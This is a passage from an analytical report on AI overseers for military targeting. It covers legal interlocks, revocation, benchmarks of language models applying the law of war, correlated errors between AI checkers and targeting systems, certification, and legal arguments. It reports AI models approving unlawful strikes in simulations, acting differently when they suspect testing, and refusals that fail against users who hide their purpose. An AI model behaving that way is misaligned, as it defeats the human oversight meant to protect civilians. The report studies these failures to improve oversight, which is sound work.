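4. Before each act, a component called the *legal interlock* compares the act with the rules. It allows the act, denies it, refers it to a named person, or forwards it to headquarters if the answer depends on information that the vehicle does not have.

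For an armed drone, a paragraph might permit attacks on rocket launchers in a particular wood until six in the morning. The rules would check the drone's position, the time and the type of target before every attack. If the interlock refers an attack to an officer, it shows the officer the exact action proposed, and approval covers only that action.

Blycha and colleagues describe this as judgement written in advance. They compare the officer to an investor who sets the prices at which a computer will buy and sell shares, and whose trades they fairly remain. The comparison works for limits on place and time but is less convincing for proportionality, where the design has the same weakness as Schmitt's preset limits for enemy tanks. Blycha and colleagues concede that the rules do not constrain anything their drafter forgot.

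If nobody can reduce a standard to a fixed rule, the plan can name a person or an AI model to assess the act. By default, that assessment informs the interlock's decision but does not determine it. The design also allows software that learns from an officer's past decisions. This software may deny an act, narrow the system's authority or ask for another approval, but it can never permit what the written rules forbid. If it errs, it may stop a lawful attack or fail to stop a bad one that the rules already allow. It also cannot extend the mission. The Geneva experts dropped a comparable safeguard in September 2026.

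#### Revocation and the accountable officer

A commander can revoke a system's authority, which also ends the authority of every system to which it has delegated tasks. On a vehicle with the special chip, the revocation message works as a hardware stop. An unauthorised learning update can also trigger revocation, which makes the architecture an enforcer in the Etzionis' sense. The log records when the authority ended and when the machine stopped, so investigators can measure the delay.

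A jammed weapon cannot receive a command to abort, so it keeps its authority to attack until it reaches a limit set before launch. If a ceasefire begins at two and that authority runs until six, the weapon could break the ceasefire at any time in those four hours. Nayak and colleagues give a system only half marks for human override if the abort command depends on a link that may fail, and an expiry time does not remove that weakness.

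The architecture also makes a named person accountable for each system. Australian defence policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI. Blycha and colleagues would record that officer, and the scope of the authority they delegate, in an instrument attached to the system. Each further delegation may narrow the authority but not widen it, and handing responsibility to another officer requires a signed amendment.

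For certain kinds of attack, the plan can require a commander's interlock and a legal officer's interlock to approve separately. Each holds part of a cryptographic key, so neither can release the weapon alone. This protects against one compromised system or one reckless officer. But an interlock can approve an attack by applying rules written earlier, so two approvals do not prove that two people looked at the target.

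#### Limits for defence

Blycha and colleagues make fairly modest claims about what the design can do in war. The commander and the legal officer still judge distinction and proportionality, and AI may inform those judgements but not make them. The weapon still needs a legal review under Article 36. When the interlock is out of contact, it works from the last information it received. The design can record that an officer approved an act but cannot ensure that the officer thought about it.

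Another weakness is that the interlock has no built-in limit on the age of intelligence, so a planner would have to add one. It can reject targeting data if the data's origin is doubtful or if someone has altered it, but the outdated record of the Minab school might have passed both tests, because a genuine file can be ten years out of date.

Many of the design's promised protections are still only claims. They need a formal specification and an analysis of how an attacker might defeat them. Supercomputer simulations are comparing the harm that AI agents cause with and without the architecture. The results are not yet out, and they would not show how a weapon behaves under jamming.

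### What armed forces use or test

The US military may have the closest thing to an AI legal adviser now in use. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says the Pentagon is reportedly using AI in Iran to recommend and rank targets and "even evaluate whether the targeting is legal". Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026) describes the function as a preliminary legal justification for a strike. The evidence is thin, since neither account explains what information the software uses, whether it ever advises against an attack, or what a lawyer does with the result. If "justification" is the right word, the tool may be helping to defend the choice of targets that another part of the system has proposed.

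Maven's published features do not establish whether it uses a second AI to check the first. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists six basic capabilities from the manufacturer's documents, including target management, planning and generative AI. Legal review of strikes is not among them, though the manufacturer does not present the list as complete. One feature uses a language model to search policies on sharing intelligence with allies, so Maven applies AI to some rules. CSIS also says people validate the labels AI puts on objects in images, and does not mention a second AI that does so.

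Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a 2024 Pentagon release according to which Maven helps the chain of command approve strikes. It also reports that NATO acquired a version in 2025. Helping officers approve strikes faster is a different task from finding reasons to refuse them.

The evidence of testing is firmer for one part of the civilian-harm checker, the software that recognises protected symbols. Lewis and Ilachinski report that field experiments by the Australian armed forces have shown this software to be useful, but they give no error rates. They present the other three functions as ideas that existing techniques could support.

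Directive 3000.09 already requires limits on time and area, the simplest part of what a mission monitor would enforce. A separate system that checks a signed mission plan before every act is still a proposal, as is the AI auditor that the Etzionis described.

Technical difficulty is only part of the reason for the slow progress. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces seeking to field equipment because it would protect civilians. Armies bought precision-guided bombs to hit targets more effectively. Any benefit to civilians was a by-product, and it does not extend to people in a house that someone has wrongly identified as a target.

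## How well AI applies the law of war

An army that wants an AI overseer to protect civilians would have to find out how often the overseer is right. This is fairly easy for a monitor that compares a drone's position with a line on a map. It is much harder for an AI legal adviser, because somebody must first settle the correct answers, and even specialists give very different answers on proportionality.

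### How far human experts agree

*Unreliable protection*, a 2020 experiment by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, asked people to judge attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a fairly small airbase. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople. The descriptions stated that no attack causing less harm would bring the same advantage, so participants had only proportionality to consider.

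Participants who accepted the target as lawful could permit the attack only if it killed no civilians, permit it almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, name a maximum number of deaths, or decline to answer. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, the academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the laypeople did. They also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the principle requires, but they did not agree on the numbers. The table gives the answers for the headquarters, with sample sizes from the fuller Hebrew report by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*.

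| Group | People who named a number | Median number of deaths allowed | Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 66 | 125 | 450 |
| Officers | 99 | 50 | 183 |
| Laypeople | 196 | 47.5 | 90 |

A quarter of these academics would have allowed no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter would have allowed 500 or more. The laypeople gave more similar answers, but they hardly distinguished between the headquarters and the airbase. In both expert groups, Americans allowed more deaths than non-Americans and disagreed more with one another.

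The samples are small, and participants had much less information than a real headquarters would have. Still, more information might not lead people to agree if they value the lives at stake differently. An earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, suggests that they do. In it, 331 lawyers and legal academics each assessed one of 16 versions of a plan for a targeted killing. They responded sensibly to the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm. But political "hawks" had a 91 per cent chance of judging a given plan proportionate, compared with 78 per cent for centrists and 52 per cent for "doves".

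An AI can therefore agree with some experts only by disagreeing with others. If planners expected an attack on the headquarters to kill 80 civilians, the median academic would permit it and the median officer would not. Whoever chooses the experts used to train or grade the AI also chooses how many civilian deaths to tolerate. The academics' answers shifted with irrelevant details of presentation. An AI might apply its threshold more consistently than people do, which is an advantage, but it would be just as consistent in applying a bad threshold.

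*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar quoted in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, would focus on what an army does before it decides to attack and how it investigates afterwards. This approach would suit an AI checker, which can establish whether planners looked at a recent image much more reliably than it can judge whether 80 deaths are too many.

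### Knowing the rule

Language models answer questions about the written rules well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, scored 95.4 per cent, and the weakest, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1 per cent.

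One sample question describes a target whose destruction would bring a "significant" military advantage and probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so the model does not have to say whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another sample question is about a general's financial disclosure form, because one of the sources is an ethics regulation. The overall score therefore does not measure only knowledge of the law of war.

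Even in this format, the models did worse when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty. Johns and colleagues regard a high score as evidence that a model is competent at structured choices, not that it is ready for autonomous use.

Models also refuse most openly unlawful requests. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models on 322 such requests, including one for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. The requests were based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. The models refused between 88.8 per cent (Mistral Large) and 100 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of them. But refusing an obviously criminal request takes little legal skill, and a model that refused everything would also have scored 100 per cent. Hernandez Delgado calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, since they may not last through a long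 exchange or against a user who hides the purpose of a request.

The models differed far more in how often they explained their refusals than in how often they refused. OpenAI's o3-mini refused and gave a reason for 8 per cent of the requests, compared with 80 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A standing instruction that listed prohibited acts and asked for legal reasons raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure from 25 to 98 per cent. An AI legal adviser would need such an instruction to be useful to staff.

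### Applying the rule to given facts

Planning an operation within the law is harder than answering questions about it. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 136 scenarios from wars since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. Nine models each played the commander and drafted a plan. Three AI judges then marked the plans against checklists written by three experts in military law.

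Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the situations where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three large models with downloadable weights complied in 75.6 to 82.2 per cent, and three small ones that can run on a laptop in 31.0 to 38.5 per cent. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Across all the models, disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total.

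Models that mentioned the relevant legal limits more often also complied more often, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to the models overlooking a rule. Reasoning step by step before deciding raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it. These findings are a reason to make an AI planner list the legal limits before it recommends anything.

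The three commercial models declined scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model declined any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. An army could not rely on a model for legal advice if it refused to answer in some wars.

Li and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes closer to testing an AI checker. Five models judged whether 27 decisions were lawful, and the researchers compared their answers with those of human experts. With the experts' checklists, the models agreed with the experts in 88.9 per cent of cases on average and wrongly judged 6.2 per cent of the lawful decisions to be unlawful. Without the checklists, agreement fell to 71.1 per cent and the error rate on lawful decisions rose to 20.0 per cent.

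The published percentages fit a sample of 13 lawful and 14 unlawful decisions. If that was the split, the models caught about 84 per cent of the violations with checklists and 63 per cent without them. The lawyers did much of the legal work in advance by turning broad principles into specific questions. An army should probably give an AI checker a lawyer's checklist instead of asking it whether a strike is lawful.

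A model that can state the rules may still break them over many turns. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In each crisis, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent of the simulations included at least one such strike, depending on the model. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

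Three of these studies tested GPT-4o. It answered 95.4 per cent of the questions correctly and refused 98.8 per cent of the unlawful requests, yet it chose an average of 1.5 civilian targets per simulation. Such choices were rare, since each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, and the menu made them unusually easy to select. Newer models may do better. But a good exam result did not reliably predict how the model would act in a long crisis, so an AI that oversees a whole campaign needs a test of similar length.

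### Getting the facts right

In most of these tests, the model received a written description and could assume it was true. A checker that applied the law perfectly could still have cleared the strike on the Minab school, because the record was reportedly out of date.

Li and colleagues tested this weakness indirectly by deleting sentences from their scenarios or replacing them with conflicting reports. They scored the resulting plans from 0 to 1 for tactical quality, not legality. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 when 40 per cent was missing and 0.52 when 60 per cent was missing. It scored 0.48 when 40 per cent was contradictory.

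The models' behaviour is more worrying than their scores. When scenarios gave less information, the models did not become more cautious or ask for what was missing. If a scenario still gave troop numbers but no longer described the civilians nearby, they often compared only the troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. An AI legal adviser that did this would hide uncertainty that a human lawyer needs to know about.

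Simple software could prevent some of this by blocking any file that has no dated image or no estimate of who lives nearby. This check requires no legal judgement, but it would not catch a false estimate that looked plausible.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a model that recognises objects in images may fail in the tropics if engineers tuned and tested it only in temperate Europe, even if they trained it on many landscapes. A civilian-harm checker trained on the same images as the targeting software could fail in the same places.

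### Whether the checker makes the same mistakes

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree often, simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how far two models agree beyond that. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

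Observed agreement on a multiple-choice question is the sum, over all the options, of the product of the probabilities that the two models give to each option. These sums are then averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. A *κ* of 0 means that the models agree as much as unrelated ones would, a negative value means that they agree less, and a value near 1 means that they make nearly all the same mistakes.

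Suppose two checkers classify strikes as lawful or unlawful, always with full confidence, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 81 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 82 per cent. If they actually agree in 95 per cent of cases, *κ* is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. Each checker is then also wrong in three-quarters of the cases the other gets wrong.

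Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model's 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41.

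They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. The questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, not targeting, and the study did not establish what caused the correlation. But armies will want the most capable models for both jobs, so buying the checker from a different company may not make it independent.

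The finding also affects how to read WARBENCH, whose three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) were among the nine models they marked. Claude ranked first, GPT second, and DeepSeek highest among the models with downloadable weights. They may simply be better models, but the ranking would have been more convincing with judges that were not being ranked themselves.

Using a different supplier for the checker also doesn't correct false information in the file. If both systems rely on the same outdated record, giving the checker a new satellite image would do more to make it independent.

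### A thousand proposed strikes

A checker's effect on a campaign depends on how many of the proposed strikes are unlawful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 are unlawful, and the checker catches 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the lawful ones.

| | Unlawful strikes | Lawful strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

The checker raises 140 flags, of which 45 are right, so about two in three are false alarms. If only five of the 1,000 strikes were unlawful, the same checker would raise 104 flags, of which only four or five would be right. Commanders who have seen many false alarms may start to dismiss flags without investigating. If they dismissed a fifth of the correct flags in the original example, they would let nine unlawful strikes through, more than the five the checker missed.

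These invented rates are fairly close to those in Li and colleagues' small experiment. With checklists, their average model would catch about 42 of the 50 unlawful strikes and raise about 58 false alarms, compared with about 31 caught and 190 false alarms without checklists.

Suppose a human reviewer also reads every file and catches half of the unlawful strikes. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the checker's, the reviewer catches half of the five that the checker missed, and 2.5 get through on average. If the same things mislead both of them, the reviewer catches none of the five, and all of them get through. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. For example, if half of the checker's misses come from false information in the file that neither can detect, and the reviewer catches half of the rest, 3.75 get through on average.

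A human reviewer may be more independent of the AI checker than another AI would be, but not completely. Goel and colleagues mention earlier research in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. The reviewer may also be prone to automation bias and treat the lack of a flag as approval.

The reviewer can catch the strikes the checker missed only by reading the 860 unflagged files. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 287 hours, compared with 47 hours for the 140 flagged files. An army short of time will be tempted to review only the flagged files. If it does, all five missed strikes will go ahead, however independent the reviewer is. The army could also have the reviewer read a random sample of the unflagged files. Reading one in ten would probably catch none of the five, but doing so for several months would show roughly how many strikes the checker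 misses.

### Certifying an overseer

Somebody should certify that an AI checker works before an army relies on it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that current certification procedures were developed for conventional systems and offer few standards for AI. They also warn that a model's performance may decline after deployment without its operators noticing.

As in a weapons review, testers need many cases. Even if a model had caught all 14 of the unlawful decisions in Li and colleagues' experiment, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about one in five. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 unlawful cases without a miss. Li and colleagues spent three to five hours on each scenario, so preparing 300 would take 900 to 1,500 hours, which is feasible for an army.

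Some AI models behave differently when they suspect that they are being tested, so passing an obvious test may be weak evidence of how a checker will behave in service. Planted files, which can also test human reviewers, would help, and testers should keep using them after the checker enters service. If the checker flagged 14 per cent of files during certification but flags 3 per cent in the field, someone should find out why, although the real strikes may be lawful more often than the test cases.

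A software change can make a certificate out of date, just as it can make a weapons review out of date. For example, engineers often compress a model to fit on a small computer by storing its internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4, its legal compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. The other two small models also lost more than half of their compliance. Testing the full model would therefore not show how a compressed copy performs inside a drone.

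Testers could report separately how often the checker misses an unlawful strike, how often it flags a lawful one, and how closely its mistakes match those of the targeting system. They can mark its answers right or wrong when it has to recognise a hospital or an outdated image, but they can mark its proportionality judgments only in cases clear enough for experts to agree. In disputed cases, they could certify that the checker reports the expected deaths accurately and sends the file to a commander.

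## Whether an AI overseer can satisfy the law

A certificate would show how often an AI checker is right, but not whether a commander who relies on it has met a legal duty. The argument for letting such a system replace a human overseer has three steps:

1. The purpose of human oversight in the law of war is to prevent unlawful harm.
2. For some attacks, an AI overseer would prevent more of that harm than a human one.
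3. For those attacks, the law should therefore accept an AI overseer in place of a human.

The argument concerns the overseer, who checks an attack, not the commander, who orders it. It is much less plausible if one treats the two roles as the same.

### Who must do the checking

The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen thinks existing law already leaves room for machines. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he argues that the rules in Article 57 "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed", and that autonomous systems may one day complete it as well as people or better. He quotes another legal scholar, Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the law focuses on humans merely because of its history. The ICRC takes the opposite view. In a 2019 paper that Jensen also quotes, it says that any AI used in an attack "must enable combatants to make these judgements"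 themselves.

The wording of Article 57 partly supports both sides. It puts the duty to verify a target on people but doesn't say what they must use. A gunner who measures the range with a laser has still measured it, and a commander who consults an instrument about proportionality still decides whether to launch. The first premise therefore applies better to establishing facts than to deciding to attack. An army could replace a second reviewer with software, since Article 57 doesn't require a second reviewer, but it would still need a person to decide on the attack.

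The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 also refers to an "assessment of legal obligations by a human". If negotiators include this phrase in the instrument they are due to draft, a person would have to make the assessment, though software could prepare it or test it afterwards.

Anyone who believes that a person must make every decision to kill and take responsibility for it will reject the first premise, however well the machine performs. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person involved in an algorithm's decisions, and several have little to do with accuracy. The table applies these reasons to a strike, and its last column is an inference.

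| Role | What the person does in a strike | Could an AI overseer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches a wrong target | Yes, if it notices errors that others miss |
| Resilience | Takes over when the weapon malfunctions | Partly, by stopping the weapon |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the attack | It can record evidence, but not the commander's own reasons |
| Dignitary | Treats the person targeted as a person | No |
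| Accountability | Answers for the result | No |
| Stand-in | Shows that the army has done something about the risk | Yes, whether or not the risk falls |
| Friction | Slows the attack down | Only if engineers make it slow |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | No |
| Interface | Explains the software's output to others | Partly |

The first premise mainly covers the corrective and resilience roles. Accountability is the hardest role to set aside on purely legal grounds. Lewis defines respect for international law as including arrangements under which someone can incur responsibility for a violation. An overseer that prevented more harm but left nobody answerable would meet only part of that definition.

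### Where an AI overseer would prevent more harm

The second premise is most secure where no human can do the checking, because an AI overseer then adds a check without replacing a human one. Once jamming cuts off a munition, its human overseer can no longer stop it, so a monitor that compares the munition's position with a line on a map needs only to be better than no check at all. Ship defences leave almost as little room for a human to intervene. Nardacci notes that a simple human reaction takes 150 to 300 milliseconds and a judgement about lethal force can take seconds, while a gun such as the American Phalanx completes its whole sequence within seconds.

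The evidence is much thinner for a planned strike on a building, where a reviewer might have 20 minutes. None of the experiments described earlier compared an AI checker with a human reviewer on the same files. The models that did well with lawyers' checklists did not have to check whether the written facts were true. Experts also disagree too widely on proportionality for anyone to say which overseer would prevent more unlawful harm. The evidence may justify adding an AI checker for these attacks, but not removing the human reviewer.

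### Overseeing the overseer

If an army needs an overseer for its AI because AI makes mistakes, an AI overseer seems to need one too, and so would a third system added to check it. Lewis's requirement that people be able to understand and assess military AI applies to both the targeting software and the AI overseer.

The chain of oversight can end with people who do not review every strike. Legal staff can oversee the checker at a sustainable pace by testing it each month with planted files. A simple checker makes the chain easier to end, because an officer can test for certain whether a monitor enforces a boundary on a map.

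*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes a system modelled on the courts, in which an algorithm makes the decisions and human experts review only those that somebody appeals. The proposal was written for a medical journal. It would greatly reduce the amount of human review, but it relies on someone with a reason to complain, and people living near a target cannot appeal before the strike. In a headquarters, the person most likely to appeal is a commander whose strike the checker has stopped, so human review would catch strikes stopped by mistake but hardly ever those cleared by mistake. An army could reduce that bias by assigning a lawyer to contest a random share of the cleared strikes on behalf of the people living nearby.

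### A checker built by the party it checks

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), a book chapter about what happens when armies express the law in software, contrasts the relatively indeterminate rules on attacks with current AI technology. The army that wants to carry out a strike will usually be the one configuring the checker, and to do so it has to turn a word like "excessive" into settings.

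Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that before software can classify anyone, people have to decide which group the law allows them to attack, how to sort individuals into that group, and which features will identify a member. Suppose an army wrongly counts all municipal police as fighters. A checker with its own cameras and a different supplier will still approve an attack on any police officer if it uses the same definition. Oversight therefore requires somebody independent to examine the definitions, in addition to independent data and an independent model.

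Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether an AI overseer satisfies the law. Lewis describes a "double black box", in which armed forces keep secret technology that is already hard to understand.

One reply is that armies already check themselves. Military lawyers work for the same side as the commanders they advise, and few people conclude that their advice is worthless. Software even has an advantage, because an investigator can read its settings and rerun a case but cannot inspect a lawyer's private leanings. But a lawyer can refuse to endorse a strike, resign or testify. An army could preserve some of that independence by allowing only legal staff outside the unit's chain of command to change the settings.

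*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry, arguing that rules written by the deploying organisation alone may control what an AI agent can reach but do not settle the authority under which it acts. For joint operations, it describes two allies whose systems both apply the restrictions of both countries, using the same version of the text. If one ally forbids strikes within 500 metres of a working hospital, the other's drone would have to observe that limit too. An ally is not neutral, since it wants to win the same war, but it has its own laws and courts, and its officers may have less at stake in a particular strike.

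### When a clean result makes people careless

A reviewer who knows that a checker will examine every strike may look less carefully. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed strikes are unlawful, and a reviewer working alone catches half of them, so 25 go ahead. With a checker in place, the reviewer catches only five. If the checker catches 90 per cent of the remaining 45, four or five unlawful strikes go ahead. If it catches only 40 per cent, 27 go ahead, which is worse than having no checker.

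The objection therefore holds for a poor checker but is much weaker for a good one. An army can tell which it has by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch before and after it introduces the system. It can also design the output to discourage reviewers from relaxing. The checker could list uncertainties and what it did not examine, such as the inside of a building, and never display the word "clear".

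A legal rule could add that a clean result from the checker does not by itself prove that anyone verified the target. But if a warning could help to convict commanders and a clean result could never help to defend them, they would have reason to leave the checker off. The rule would work better if commanders also had a duty to use the checker.

### A possible duty to use an AI checker

Article 57 may already imply a duty to use an AI checker. If a force has a reliable checker that takes ten seconds to run, using it is feasible before almost any planned strike, and a commander would need a reason to skip it.

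Wolf provides much of the legal basis for this argument. Wolf argues that precautions outside the human operator's role are possible and sometimes necessary, whereas lawyers have concentrated on the operator's time, knowledge and biases. Applying this to a second AI is an inference, because Wolf is discussing the software that helps to select targets and still considers human oversight essential. The inference is reasonable because Wolf takes the aim of verification to be a lower probability of attacking civilians by mistake, and a checker may lower that probability whether or not the checker is part of the targeting software.

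A duty to use a checker is easier to defend than a duty to build or buy one. Nardacci argues only that a state may have to justify leaving out a safeguard that is technically achievable. He suggests asking whether:

- a prototype has worked in a relevant environment,
- the safeguard responds within the weapon's own decision time,
- engineers have suitable training data from representative places,
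- somebody independent can test its performance.

A procurement officer could use this list more easily than the word "feasible". Nardacci also thinks compliance may depend more on that officer's decision than on the operator's when a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

A duty that depends on available means is stricter for rich armies. A poor force without a checker doesn't break the rule by not running one, so the same attack on a house could be lawful for that force and unlawful for an army that left its checker off. The law already produces such differences with surveillance drones and precision bombs. These differences are uncomfortable because the people in the house need protection whoever attacks them, and because an army could limit its duties by not buying the equipment. Shared software, such as the emblem recognisers that Galliott and Scholz proposed, would narrow the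 gap. If an ally offered its checker, a poorer force could hardly call it unavailable, but it might have good reasons to decline, such as having to send its target files abroad or rely on software tuned for a different country.

#### Ignoring a warning

A commander who ignores a warning is in a weaker legal position than one who never received it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) rejects the argument that commanders "should have known" what an autonomous system would do merely because they knew what it could do. The system may act so fast that it produces no information to put them on notice before the harm occurs. A checker's warning does put them on notice, because it concerns a particular strike and arrives beforehand, and it also leaves a record.

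How much the warning proves depends on what it contained. "Three children in the courtyard at 14:06", with an image attached, gives the commander a specific fact. A risk score of 0.7 gives much less information, especially if two in three of the system's flags are false alarms. One vague flag would rarely prove the knowledge that the International Criminal Court normally requires, though it could help show recklessness in a court that accepts that standard. The state could be responsible whether the warning was specific or vague, because its forces had a feasible way to check the target and did not use it. If judges adopted the broader command responsibility that Scharf and Bazzy favour, a general who received weekly counts of dismissed warnings and did nothing might also be liable.

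Punishing every officer who overrides a warning would lead commanders to treat advice as an order, even when the advice was wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar pressure on American doctors, from an algorithm that scores patients on their risk of misusing prescription drugs. Its maker says the score does not replace a doctor's judgement, but doctors who prescribe to a high-scoring patient risk prosecution, so they have good reason to follow it. It would be fairer to let commanders override a warning if they record what they checked and why they went ahead, and to penalise them for overriding it without checking.

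### Adviser, veto, approver or auditor

The legal objections to an AI overseer depend largely on what its answer can do. The same software for detecting civilians could fill any of four roles:

| Role | What its answer does | If it misses an unlawful attack | If it objects to a lawful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Informs the person who decides | That person may still notice | The person may investigate or lose time |
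| Veto | Can stop an attack that a person has ordered | The attack goes ahead on the person's order | The army loses the attack |
| Approver | Can release an attack without a further human decision | An attack that nobody examined goes ahead | The army loses the attack |
| Auditor | Informs investigators afterwards | The error may recur | Investigators lose time |

Using AI as an adviser or auditor raises few legal objections, since people still make the decisions. But an audit takes place after the attack it examines, so it cannot count as a precaution in that attack.

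Letting an AI checker veto attacks is easier to justify than letting it approve them, because a veto can only prevent attacks. An attack goes ahead only if a person has ordered it and the checker has not objected. If the checker misses something, the result is the same as without a checker, provided that people have not become careless by relying on it. People who want fewer civilian deaths can accept this arrangement, and so can most people who insist that a person must decide to kill. Article 57 also favours it, because it assigns the duties of planning to particular people but does not do so for the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

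An AI that approves attacks may mistakenly release a weapon against people whom no human would have chosen to attack. Using one would not always be unlawful, since on the ICRC's reading people may authorise strikes in advance within tight limits. But no person would check whether those limits were still sound when the weapon fired.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when the checker fails. If an attack proceeds unless the checker blocks it, a broken camera lets the attack go ahead, just as an empty street would. If the attack needs both a human order and a positive clearance from the checker, a broken camera stops it. The second design is a stricter veto. It may look like approval by machine, but the machine's clearance is never enough by itself to start an attack.

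A veto protects people only if holding fire is safe, and in missile defence it often isn't. Suppose a battery guards a town, and its checker suspects that an approaching object is an airliner with 200 people aboard. If the object is a missile, holding fire will lead to an average of 40 deaths in the town. Let *p* be the probability that it is an airliner, and assume that the battery never misses. Firing then leads to an average of 200*p* deaths, and holding fire to 40(1 − *p*). Holding fire saves lives only if *p* is above one-sixth, so a veto triggered by the slightest doubt would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

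In this case the software's threshold trades one group of lives against another, and people should set it in advance for the place and the traffic expected that day. They can also make mistakes less likely by closing the airspace to civilian flights or connecting the battery to air traffic control. The problem is milder when soldiers under fire call for an air strike and a false alarm delays it.

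### What lawmakers should ask

Crootof and colleagues warn lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they see that an algorithm lacks judgement, add a person to supply it, and assume the pair will combine the strengths of both. Advocates of AI overseers can make the same mistake by proposing a machine wherever people are slow or inattentive.

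In Michigan, for example, a computer system accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when it acted alone, and 44 per cent were wrong when a person reviewed them. The reviewers appear to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed. Even with review, an error rate of 44 per cent is very bad.

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers specify which role the person should fill, take account of the setting, and regulate the whole system of people and machines. One of their examples is the 2017 collision between the American destroyer *John McCain* and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed some of its safeguards. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars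 to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Investigators of a mistaken strike could similarly look only at the officer who dismissed an alert, without examining who had set the system to raise 40 alerts an hour.

If an AI checker is used, lawmakers could ask how many unlawful strikes it and the reviewer catch together, compared with each alone, and whose decision stands when they disagree. They could also require one official to be responsible for the combination. Otherwise, one company might supply the targeting software and another the checker, and each product might pass its own tests even though the two fail together.

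Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, would require an agency to answer questions about a system before adopting it. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid blame. A weak AI checker could likewise make a bad targeting system seem acceptable.

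Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. Green also considers how trustworthy an algorithm is and how much discretion a decision needs. By those measures, an army could justify relying on a machine to enforce a map boundary long before it could justify relying on one to judge proportionality.

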